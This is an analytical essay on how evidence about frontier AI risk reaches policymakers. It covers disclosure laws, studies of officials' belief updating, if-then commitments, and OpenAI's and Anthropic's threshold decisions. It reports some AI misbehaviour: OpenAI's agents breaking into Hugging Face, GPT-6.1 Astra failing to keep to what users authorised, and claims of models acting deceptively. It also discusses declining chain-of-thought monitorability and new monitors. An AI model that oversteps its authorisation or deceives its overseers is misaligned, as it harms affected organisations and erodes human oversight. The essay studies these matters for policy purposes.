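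Casper and colleagues compare calls for more proof about AI with similar calls from industries that did turn out to cause serious harm. The similarity is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because companies have reason to ask for more proof whenever a rule would cost them money. If makers of harmless products ask for it as often as makers of harmful ones, the request has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. A fair test would also include cases where the feared harm did not occur.

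The tobacco case also differs because researchers could count smokers who had died, whereas an AI-enabled biological attack that has not happened has no victims to count. Climate change is a closer match, because the early warnings were forecasts of harm that nobody had yet observed. Academic scientists had independently made similar forecasts, so disclosure by the companies would have given officials little new science, but it would have shown that the companies did not believe the doubts they expressed in public.

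AI developers have been more open than the tobacco companies about some dangers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says it does not assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. The parallel does support a narrower point, that the people who know most about a product may profit from how others understand it. That is a good reason to require disclosure and independent checks, but it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

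### What three state laws make companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new model of this size, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

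Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must explain what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

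None of this triggers a decision about a model, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to report, makes false statements or breaks its own plan, but a company that truthfully discloses an alarming test result has complied. A bad result is not in itself an incident, and the developer may publish its summary on the day it releases the model, so the governor could learn of the result at the same time as the model's first customers.

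New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. They must report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Here too, the fines are for failing to report or for making false statements, and they can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

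Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. NPR found in autumn 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluations, and the EU's AI Act only recommends them, so for now developers can largely choose whether to let outsiders check their work. An audit could help with the problem of unpublished tests by comparing a company's public claims with its private records. Its value will depend on what the auditors may see and who chooses and pays them. Auditing a company's procedures also doesn't test its models, and a company could follow its safety plan perfectly while building a very dangerous system.

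### Whether disclosure rules would work

Companies object to the cost. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, including the expensive risk assessments. That is a good answer for companies that keep their promises, though they would still have to meet different deadlines in different states. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that heavy requirements can favour established companies over start-ups. SB 53 uses a revenue limit to exempt small companies from most of its duties, which is a drawback if one of them has a dangerous model.

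Disclosure can be dangerous too, since a detailed account of a successful test may help an attacker. This is a strong argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against telling the government, which can receive the full document while the public gets a redacted one. A company could still use security as an excuse to redact an embarrassing result. SecureBio partly addresses this problem by saying, when it withholds something, whether the missing information would materially affect its conclusions.

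Another worry is that nobody will read the reports. A state emergency office that receives a technical summary every three months needs staff who can tell a serious warning from a routine one, and a disclosure requirement does not provide them. Casper and colleagues expect documents to change companies' behaviour anyway, because managers take more care when a court or journalist might one day read what they wrote. The tobacco companies' internal papers did eventually matter in this way, but late. Lawsuits brought them to light, and a 1998 settlement, reached more than four decades after evidence against smoking emerged, committed the companies to payments estimated at $200 billion or more over 25 years.

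The fear that others will read their records can also discourage companies from looking for danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against emailing a supervisor about a possible design fault, because the email could help the other side in a lawsuit. A developer that must report what it finds may decide to run fewer tests. SB 53 makes companies follow their own safety plans, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep those plans vague. If courts could compare companies' records, as Casper and colleagues propose, a developer with sparse records would look careless, but only if its competitors had kept better ones.

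Legislators could instead name the tests that every large developer must run, so that no company could avoid a bad result by not testing for it. They would then have to keep the list up to date, and a new test can be too easy by the time it is ready, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

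## How officials change their minds

Disclosure rules can get a test result to an official, but they can't make her believe it or act on it. Economists and political scientists have studied both belief and action by giving real officials new evidence and recording what they did with it. The experiments below were about preschool programmes, school enrolment, care for the elderly and tax collection, not AI, so some of the findings apply to AI policy better than others.

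### How much weight officials give a new study

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. In the first, held during conference breaks, 764 officials from 579 municipalities estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Almost half of the officials were mayors. They then learned the location and size of a real study of such a programme, chosen at random, and could bid for its result with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. The researchers gave 80% to 90% of participants the result whatever they bid, so that keen bidders were not the only ones to see results.

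On average, the officials bid 45 of their 100 tickets, worth about $36, for the evidence, and 99% bid something. After seeing a result, they moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the study's. On the scale the researchers used, an extra year of Brazilian high school corresponds to a gain of 0.2. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 and read a study that found 0.7 would typically end up at 0.5. A second study moved people about 30% less than the first, which makes sense if they had already learned something from the first.

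About 43% of officials moved their estimates part of the way towards the study's figure, 28% did not change them, 13% overshot the figure and 15% moved in the opposite direction. Some of this variation is an artefact of the tablet, which accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1, so a small change could go unrecorded or look larger than it was. An official who was already confident might also have had good reason to ignore one more study, though it is odd to bid for a result and then disregard it.

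The Brazilian officials gave larger studies more weight, but less than they should have under a standard statistical model. In that model, the ratio of the weight on a study to the weight on the earlier belief rises in proportion to the number of people studied. A Colombian study covered 1,420 people and a Jamaican one 130, so the ratio should have been 10.9 times as high for the Colombian study, but it was only 1.8 times as high. Under the model, an official who gives the small study a third of the weight and her earlier belief two thirds should give the large study about 85%. If she behaved like the Brazilian officials, she would give it about 47%.

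The model assumes that only sample size limits what an official can learn from a study. But an official who doubts that a Colombian programme would work the same way in her own town has reason to be cautious about the results, however many people took part, so some of the shortfall may be reasonable.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, also measured how sure people were. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. The researchers then showed them hypothetical results, randomly set above or below what each person expected. Some results had a narrow confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably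 consistent with the data), and others had a wide one.

The policymakers started with the highest expectations and the most certainty, although they knew the research least well. All the groups tended to move further towards good news than towards bad, and they paid too little attention to how wide the interval was. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six studies. She would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 4.1 expected by someone who began with the same beliefs and reasoned perfectly. She would also be much too sure of her estimate, with a range of likely values 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

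Neither bias appears in every version of the analysis. When Vivalt and Coville counted only people whose updated belief fell between their earlier one and the new result, the preference for good news was no longer statistically significant. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference in Brazil and did not find it. Both teams found that people respond too weakly to how precise a study is, so that finding is safer to rely on.

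Presenting results differently may help officials judge how precise they are. In a follow-up, Vivalt and Coville asked 877 online workers, who were not officials, how much they would pay for results of varying precision. The workers offered more for a result with a 99% confidence interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, although the two contain identical information. They judged precision better, though still not well, when told the sample size instead of a confidence interval.

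For example, a busy official who reads about the biology trial described earlier may remember only the combined estimate, that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and forget how wide the interval around it was. If her briefing says that four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it, she can see more easily how little can be concluded from the trial.

But a preference for large samples can mislead. An official who has learned to distrust small studies might dismiss AISI's ten runs of The Last Ones, even though they were enough to show that Claude Mythos Preview could complete the attack. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in American states and districts preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational research. An official with the same preferences might find a large survey of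 chatbot users as convincing as a randomised uplift study, even though people who choose to use AI may be more skilled to begin with.

### Misreading evidence that conflicts with political views

The Brazilian officials had little political reason to prefer one answer to another. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) chose the question of whether public bodies or private firms should provide public services because politicians disagree on it. In November 2014 they invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 responded.

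The councillors first gave their views on public and private provision. They then saw invented figures on the performance of two suppliers and had to say which had done better. The comparison took some arithmetic but had only one correct answer. Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled A and B, while others saw them labelled public and private. If councillors made mistakes only because the arithmetic was hard, the labels would make no difference.

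The labels did make a difference, as councillors tended to misread the figures when the correct answer went against their politics. A closely related experiment from the same period, with 889 Danish councillors, suggests how large the effect can be. The chance of a correct answer was 92% when the figures fully supported a councillor's views, but 57%, only a little better than guessing, when they fully contradicted those views.

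In another experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues varied how much information the councillors received, all of it pointing to the same supplier. The councillors' prior attitudes influenced their answers more when there was more evidence. Danish citizens who took the same survey two years later behaved in much the same way. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce the influence of prior attitudes, because earlier research had suggested that people defend their views against a little contrary information but give way when there is a lot of it.

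Asking politicians to justify their answers did not help either. Danish councillors who knew they would have to do so put in more effort but relied even more on their existing attitudes, whereas members of the public under the same condition relied on theirs less. One possible reason is that voters and journalists punish politicians who seem inconsistent. If so, a public hearing on AI could make a legislator who has already taken a position defend it harder, while a private briefing might leave her more room to change her mind.

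These were short surveys with invented data, on an issue that had divided Danish parties for decades. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few politicians, at least in Denmark, can stay credible if they keep denying unambiguous evidence. They therefore expect evidence to change political attitudes eventually. Their argument is less reassuring for AI, where the evidence is seldom unambiguous and a model may be on the market within weeks.

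Hjort and colleagues found no tendency among Brazilian officials to favour results that confirmed their existing views. This is compatible with the Danish finding, because preschool programmes were not tied to party identity in the way that outsourcing was in Denmark, and the Brazilian officials received a single number, while the Danish officials had to work out the answer themselves. The experiments suggest that evidence about AI will persuade politicians more easily when the parties have not yet committed to a position and someone has already done the calculations.

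An official who is unmoved by evidence is not necessarily biased. The Danish researchers could identify errors because they had written the correct answer into the table. Nobody has such an answer for the risk of an AI catastrophe. The sceptics and worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project were still far apart after eight weeks of work, and the researchers expected the answer to even one of the best questions to close little of the gap. A legislator who barely reacts to a single test may therefore be reasoning as carefully as the project's participants did. But if she says that a model failed a test it passed, she is making the kind of mistake the Danish councillors made.

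### From belief to action

The second Brazilian experiment followed mayors long enough to see whether they acted. It began at a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, with 1,818 municipalities in the sample. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of the mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained what the letters said and what trials had found, such as a 10% rise in payment from simple reminders in Peru. Each mayor who attended received a printed summary.

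Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32% of municipalities in the group without invitations used some form of reminder. Attending the session raised the chance of using one by about 10 percentage points. Mayors and tax officials gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

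This is a large effect for a 45-minute talk, but it is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from about zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the effect of sending an invitation was closer to 4 points. If about 68% of municipalities would not have used reminders without the session, a gain of 10 points means that the session changed policy in roughly one in seven of those municipalities.

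The session reduced the average gap between what officials thought the letters achieved and the figure they were given by about a fifth, both among mayors and among tax staff who had not attended. The experiment cannot show how many mayors believed the evidence and still did nothing, because the researchers did not measure each mayor's beliefs before the session. It also cannot separate the effect of the evidence from that of the advice, since some mayors might have sent the letters if a respected organisation had recommended them without presenting evidence.

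In Vivalt and Coville's survey, people acted on uncertainty more than their stated beliefs would suggest. The researchers asked 308 participants to divide a small sum between cash transfers to families, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Participants who saw estimates for cash transfers that were one percentage point higher on average gave cash transfers 7.1 points more of the money. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave cash transfers 8.4 points less and research 5.7 points more. This resembles the evidence-seeking policies described earlier, since people who were unsure whether a programme worked spent more on finding out.

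It is easy to persuade a mayor to send reminder letters, because they are cheap, bring in revenue that the mayor can spend, and have no organised opponents. Some responses to an AI test are similar, such as advising hospitals to repair software flaws faster. Delaying the release of a model is harder. The official needs a legal power, the company will object, and if the delay works, nobody can point to the attack it prevented. The Brazilian result is therefore better evidence of whether officials will pass on advice after an alarming test than of whether they will restrict a product.

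### The evidence that reaches American regulators

Researchers choose what officials see in an experiment, but in ordinary policymaking many groups compete to supply the evidence. When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite written comments from the public and consider them before it decides. Agencies also ask for comments while they are still gathering information.

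In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) wanted to test a common worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. An industry can do this by flooding a regulator with technical information that only the industry can produce. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI issued by ten agencies. They used language models to find and classify the sources cited in each comment, and checked samples by hand.

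The comments gave little support to this worry. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited fewer sources than those from any other group except individuals. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every source businesses cited.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
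| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (not significant) | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 (not significant) |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 (not significant) |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Their trade associations relied more on law and government documents, so firms may be leaving the formal argument to their associations. Tran and colleagues contrast the thin sourcing with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and suggest that such calls may be a way to delay regulation. The data don't support that suggestion, because citation counts measure how well a comment documents its claims, not how much an official can learn from it. A company may describe its own unpublished tests in a comment without citing anything, and an official might learn more from that description than from a dozen references.

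Businesses also resembled other commenters in citing their own work. More than half of 779 commenters cited work from their own organisation at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. The type of organisation is therefore a poor guide to whether a source is independent, so a regulator who wants to know has to check who wrote it.

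About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which are papers released before peer review. All types of commenter cited them at broadly similar rates. Of the different preprints cited, 44% had later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Preprints shorten the evidence lag, but the agency then needs staff who can judge a paper without the help of peer review.

The sample leaves out more than 10,000 comments, mostly from individuals, because they were less than two pages long. It also leaves out proposals that never led to a government response. Its main limitation is that it shows what people sent but not whether it changed a regulator's mind. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that this is because agencies acknowledge comments partly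 to protect their rules in court. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and testimony to Congress, so an industry could have great influence while citing very little.

Officials may also disagree because they have read different things. Furnas and others, whose study Tran and colleagues also cite, examined the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main parties. Both sides had cited only 5% of the papers. Two legislators who read such different papers could each weigh the evidence fairly and still disagree more than before.

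### When to believe a warning

Hjort and colleagues presented their evidence through an organisation the mayors trusted, with the names of well-known universities attached. They caution that mayors might have reacted differently to the same findings from a think tank or a newspaper. This caution matters more for AI, because the first evidence of a dangerous capability often comes from the company that built the model.

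A developer's warning about its own model can be an admission against its interest or an advertisement, since a model that is dangerously good at hacking is presumably also good at programming. How much an official should react depends on how often she thinks a developer would issue such a warning without having found anything dangerous. Suppose she starts with a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous, and believes that a developer that had found a danger would announce it 80% of the time. If she thinks a developer that had found nothing would issue a similar warning 10% of the time, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises her estimate to about 30%. If she thinks companies exaggerate for publicity and puts that 10% at 40% instead, the ratio is 2 and her estimate rises to just under 10%.

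Two officials who disagree in this way are disagreeing about the company, so another warning from it would do little to help them agree. They would learn more from an action that a company would be unlikely to take for publicity alone. A developer that postpones a profitable release, citing a test result, gives up money, which makes its warning harder to dismiss, though it might have other reasons for the delay. An outside tester's result also helps if the tester had enough access and no stake in the outcome.

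Outside experts can also profit from alarm. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society about how to make AI more secure. Their recommendations include standards for red-teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells both services, and Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop where experts refined the priorities. The paper discloses these ties and says that the recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Its independent reviewers read the disclosure first and had to check whether the method favoured anyone with a financial interest.

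This disclosure is specific enough for an official to apply it to one recommendation at a time, which she could not do with a general statement that some authors work in the industry. The experts' top priority, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, is not among the proposals that the disclosure connects to Irregular's business. The official therefore has less reason to discount that strategy than the proposal for red-teaming standards, though those standards may still be a good idea.

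### How far the findings apply to AI

Officials will probably respond to new evidence about AI as slowly and unevenly as they do to other evidence. Vivalt and Coville found no significant differences in bias between policymakers, aid staff and researchers, so there is little reason to expect officials who work on AI to be an exception. Getting officials' attention is also likely to be difficult. Most of the invited Brazilian mayors skipped a short session on how to raise more revenue, and officials would have to find the same kind of time for a technical briefing on AI.

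The effect of a preference for good news is less clear. In development policy, good news means that a programme works. An AI model's high score on a hacking test is bad news to a security official but may be good news to a minister who wants a successful AI industry. If both give more weight to good news, the same result could lead two parts of one government to different conclusions.

Timing is another difference. Hjort and colleagues measured what mayors had done after 15 to 24 months. A reminder letter works as well at the end of that time as at the beginning, but newer models would by then have replaced any AI system an official had heard about.

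The most important difference is that the Brazilian mayors learned that a particular policy worked, which is the last of the four claims in a warning about AI. Most AI tests address only the first claim, that the system has the capability. Suppose an official gives that claim a probability of 80%, and thinks there is a 50% chance that someone would then misuse the capability and a 50% chance that severe harm would follow. Her overall probability of severe harm is 20%. A perfect capability test could raise it only to 25%. If evidence that safeguards are easy to get past raised her estimate of the chance of misuse from 50% to 80%, her overall probability would rise to 32%. It is therefore worth asking which claims the official doubts before running another test.

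## Decisions by thresholds set in advance

Some researchers and companies try to decide in advance what should follow from a test result. They set a capability threshold, a level of capability at which specified measures are required, before any model has reached it.

### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain measures in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those measures are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) with an example about chemical and biological weapons. A usable commitment has to specify the capability, the test that would reveal it, the measures required, and who judges whether the model has the capability.

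In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses the threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

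Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed this line, because it would involve making and releasing a weapon. Karnofsky suggests several substitutes, including laboratory work with a harmless stand-in, as in the biology trial described earlier. In another, which needs no AI, researchers let one group of participants exchange messages with a human expert, compare them with a group that has no expert, and see where the expert helps most. They can then turn the conversations into questions for quick automated tests. If even a human expert makes little difference, an AI adviser is probably less dangerous than people feared.

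Quick tests are usually easier than the tasks they stand for, so Karnofsky wants the measures to take effect when a model appears close to the threshold, which leaves a safety margin.

The weakest part of voluntary thresholds is who judges whether they have been crossed, since the developer usually runs and interprets the tests. Two of the three company policies that Karnofsky compared brought the board or the wider company into important decisions and mentioned plans for outside audits. He expects regulation to become necessary eventually, because voluntary promises are unlikely to stop companies from pursuing a large commercial opportunity.

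### Why sceptics and worriers might sign the same promise

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, argues in his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that these commitments avoid the dispute about how fast AI will improve. People who think dangerous capabilities are far away or imaginary should have little to object to, because if they are right, the measures will never be required. Those who expect such capabilities soon will have a plan ready when the capabilities arrive. Until then, a company only has to write the plan and test its models regularly, as Transformer pointed out in an article on evidence-based policy.

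Suppose a sceptic and a worried colleague are considering a commitment to test for a dangerous capability and to take safety measures if a model crosses a set line. The sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will cross the line in the next two years, and his colleague thinks the chance is 60%. Both believe that a model past the line would have a 10% chance of causing 20 units of harm, and that the measures would prevent all of it. The measures would then prevent 2 units of expected harm and impose a burden of 1 unit, a net gain of 1 if the line is crossed. If testing adds a burden of 0.02 units, the sceptic expects a net gain of 0.03 from the commitment (5% of 1, minus 0.02) and his colleague expects 0.58. Both should sign, although their estimates of how likely the measures are to be needed differ by a factor of 12.

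A third official agrees with the sceptic about timing but thinks a model past the line would have only a 1% chance of causing the harm. For him the measures are worth 0.2 units and still cost 1, so he should refuse to sign. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can therefore accept the same if-then commitment, but only if they agree about what would follow from it. Of the four claims in a warning about AI, signatories have to agree in advance on the last three.

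The Danish councillors in the experiment misread figures that went against their political views, which is another reason to agree on a threshold early. A legislator who has publicly accepted one would find it harder to misread the evidence in this way. But the experiment did not test whether agreeing on a threshold beforehand would have helped, and a legislator could still dispute whether a model had crossed it.

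Commitments also affect what companies do before any model reaches a threshold. Painter says that managers tend to see security and safety teams as optional extras until they realise that missing safeguards could delay the next model. In his experience, companies that write such a policy hire more people for this work. A commitment can also shift the debate about open-weight models from whether they are good or bad to which capabilities would make a model's weights too dangerous to publish.

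*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, takes a harsher view. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if, for example, models showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have now met, or nearly met, every condition on its list, and that companies should pause as though they had made the commitment. This is weaker evidence than a real broken promise, because the author chose the conditions knowing what had happened since 2020. But it suggests that people may grow used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write the conditions down early.

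### What makes the promises hard to keep

Painter's first worry is that nobody outside the developer will check its reasoning. A developer may publish dozens of test results without claiming that they show the limit of what its model can do. To support the claim that a model is below a threshold, the developer would need to give it harder and harder tasks until it failed, then explain why those failures rule out the dangerous capability. Painter wants outside experts to review that argument the way scientists review each other's papers.

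The argument that models are not capable enough to be dangerous is also getting harder to make. METR spent months designing research tasks that would take an expert eight hours, and found that models already did about as well as people did in their first two hours on the tasks. Painter feared that companies would go on making half-hearted claims that their models were incapable, instead of showing that safeguards would contain them.

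Small companies may also lack the staff to meet the proposed security requirements. Some companies near the front of AI research have fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean stopping all research and moving the entire staff to security.

The hardest question is what a developer should do if a rival crosses the threshold first. METR's original proposal let a developer continue past its own threshold if it believed the risk from other companies' AI was already intolerable, but it had to tell the authorities and press for government action. Painter thought it quite likely that companies would feel pressure to continue past their thresholds. He wanted those that gave in to admit openly that they were no longer managing the risk adequately, because governments might then impose the same limit on everyone.

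Karnofsky adds that the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents, which people may have to notice and correct as they occur.

### Acting because a danger cannot be ruled out

When models first approached the thresholds, the evidence did not show clearly whether they had crossed them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its ASL-3 level, which are meant to stop criminal groups from stealing a model's weights and to make misuse for biological weapons much harder. Anthropic applied these protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had the capability that called for them, though it had not concluded that it did. OpenAI set out similar precautions in June 2025, as its models approached the "high" threshold for biology. Both companies did what they had promised, earlier than a strict reading of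 their thresholds required, and neither kept a model off the market for long.

"Cannot rule out" is an unusual standard of evidence because it can be met whether the chance of danger is 1% or 40%. It best suits measures that impose little burden. If safeguards impose a burden of 0.2 units and would prevent 20 units of harm, they are worthwhile at any probability of danger above 1%. If a long halt would impose a burden of 5 units and prevent the same harm, it is worthwhile only above 25%. A company can therefore consistently add safeguards as a precaution while refusing to halt on the same evidence, though it should say what probability would make it halt.

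OpenAI used the same standard for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can independently find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights.

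More tests followed. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

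Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT subscribers were due to get it within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to repair their own systems.

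The safeguards also required more computing power and delayed training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new monitoring system examines Astra's internal activity as it produces each token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The system adds about 20% to the computing power needed, and OpenAI made it compulsory for training its most capable models. Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said that this training would wait until it met the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that, until then, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

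The test results made costly safeguards compulsory and led OpenAI to stop some work and limit what the public could use, but they did not prevent the release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the stricter safeguards both to the early evidence about Astra and to an incident in July in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face.

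### Whether OpenAI followed its rule or changed it

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set limits based on how a model scored with its safeguards in place. As quoted in the Carnegie Endowment paper, the framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if that score was "medium" or below, and to develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these scores with a requirement that a model at the Critical level have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk, both during development and before release.

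Astra's release followed the later rule. It might also have followed the earlier one if OpenAI had judged that the safeguards lowered the model's score from Critical to medium. But that claim would have been more specific than the claim that the safeguards were sufficient, and outsiders could more easily have challenged it.

On 18 August 2026, 11 days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. The changes it announced that day mostly made the requirements stricter, although changing a rule while a model is approaching the framework's highest threshold looks suspicious. The company had also found a gap in its monitoring. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Leaving the rules unchanged after learning this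 would be harder to defend than changing them.

A greater concern is that OpenAI itself wrote the definition of the Critical level, decided that Astra met it and then decided that the safeguards were good enough. The definition leaves plenty of room for judgement. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's finding that Astra failed against the best-defended targets to argue that the model was still below the Critical level. It deserves some credit for choosing the more cautious reading.

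The evidence is less clear about the safeguards than about the capability. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. InfoQ reports that the company's own safety document for Astra described a substantial decline in how well this reasoning can be monitored. The monitor that examines Astra's internal activity may make up for some of the decline. To check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, an official would need test results for the safeguards as well as for the model.

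In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

This is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release, and the test measured the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. A model can have all the safeguards that the capability thresholds require and still be unfit for release because it ignores instructions. No regulator ordered the delay, though, and OpenAI could have released the model anyway.

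### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the development or release of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 a new version dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

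The best argument for the change is that a company pausing alone may prevent very little harm. In the earlier example, a measure that costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm is worthwhile above a 5% probability of danger. If a rival will soon release an equally capable model that would cause 90% of the same harm anyway, the pause would prevent only 2 units and is worthwhile only above a 50% probability. The company that pauses may also lose money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. On this view, the old promise would have penalised the developer that took the danger most seriously, and it was worth little if nobody expected a company to keep it.

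On the other hand, every developer can make the same argument about its rivals. Each would then continue because the others did, although all of them might prefer a general pause. The new condition also removes the promise in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. A government that had relied on Anthropic to stop on its own had to revise its plans in February 2026, whatever it thought of the company's reasons.

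Before either company made these changes, Karnofsky (2024) defended frequent revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compares if-then commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. Waiting for methods as thorough as those of the nuclear industry could take decades. He suggests that critics should pay less attention to gaps in the first version and more to how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open.

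By that standard revision is good, but it makes the policies less useful to an official who wants to know what a company will do next year. She can ask whether a change responds to something the company learned about the risk, and whether it makes the requirements stricter or weaker. OpenAI added a monitoring requirement after its earlier assumptions failed. Anthropic removed a requirement mainly because of competition, and not because it had better evidence about what its models could do, though the decision may still have been right.

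Transformer described three views on who should control such commitments. Companies could make them voluntarily, the law could require companies to write their own and follow them, or governments could write the commitments for them. Its author preferred the second option, because companies under competitive pressure break promises that nobody enforces, and governments don't yet know enough to choose the thresholds. California's SB 53 is similar in that it makes large developers follow their published plans. But if a company may rewrite its plan, the law holds it only to the latest version.

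### Who has to prove what

Critics argue that if-then commitments put the burden of proof on the wrong side. *Taking control* (Miotti 2023, cited by other researchers as Miotti and Akash Wasil) objects that these commitments treat an AI model as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous.

Miotti adds that the tests would need a complete list of dangerous scenarios, which nobody has, and that companies can drop their promises whenever they decide that a competitor is too dangerous. The change in Anthropic's policy supports the second objection. Miotti also complained that such policies need not specify whether a company will pause, although Anthropic's did until 2026.

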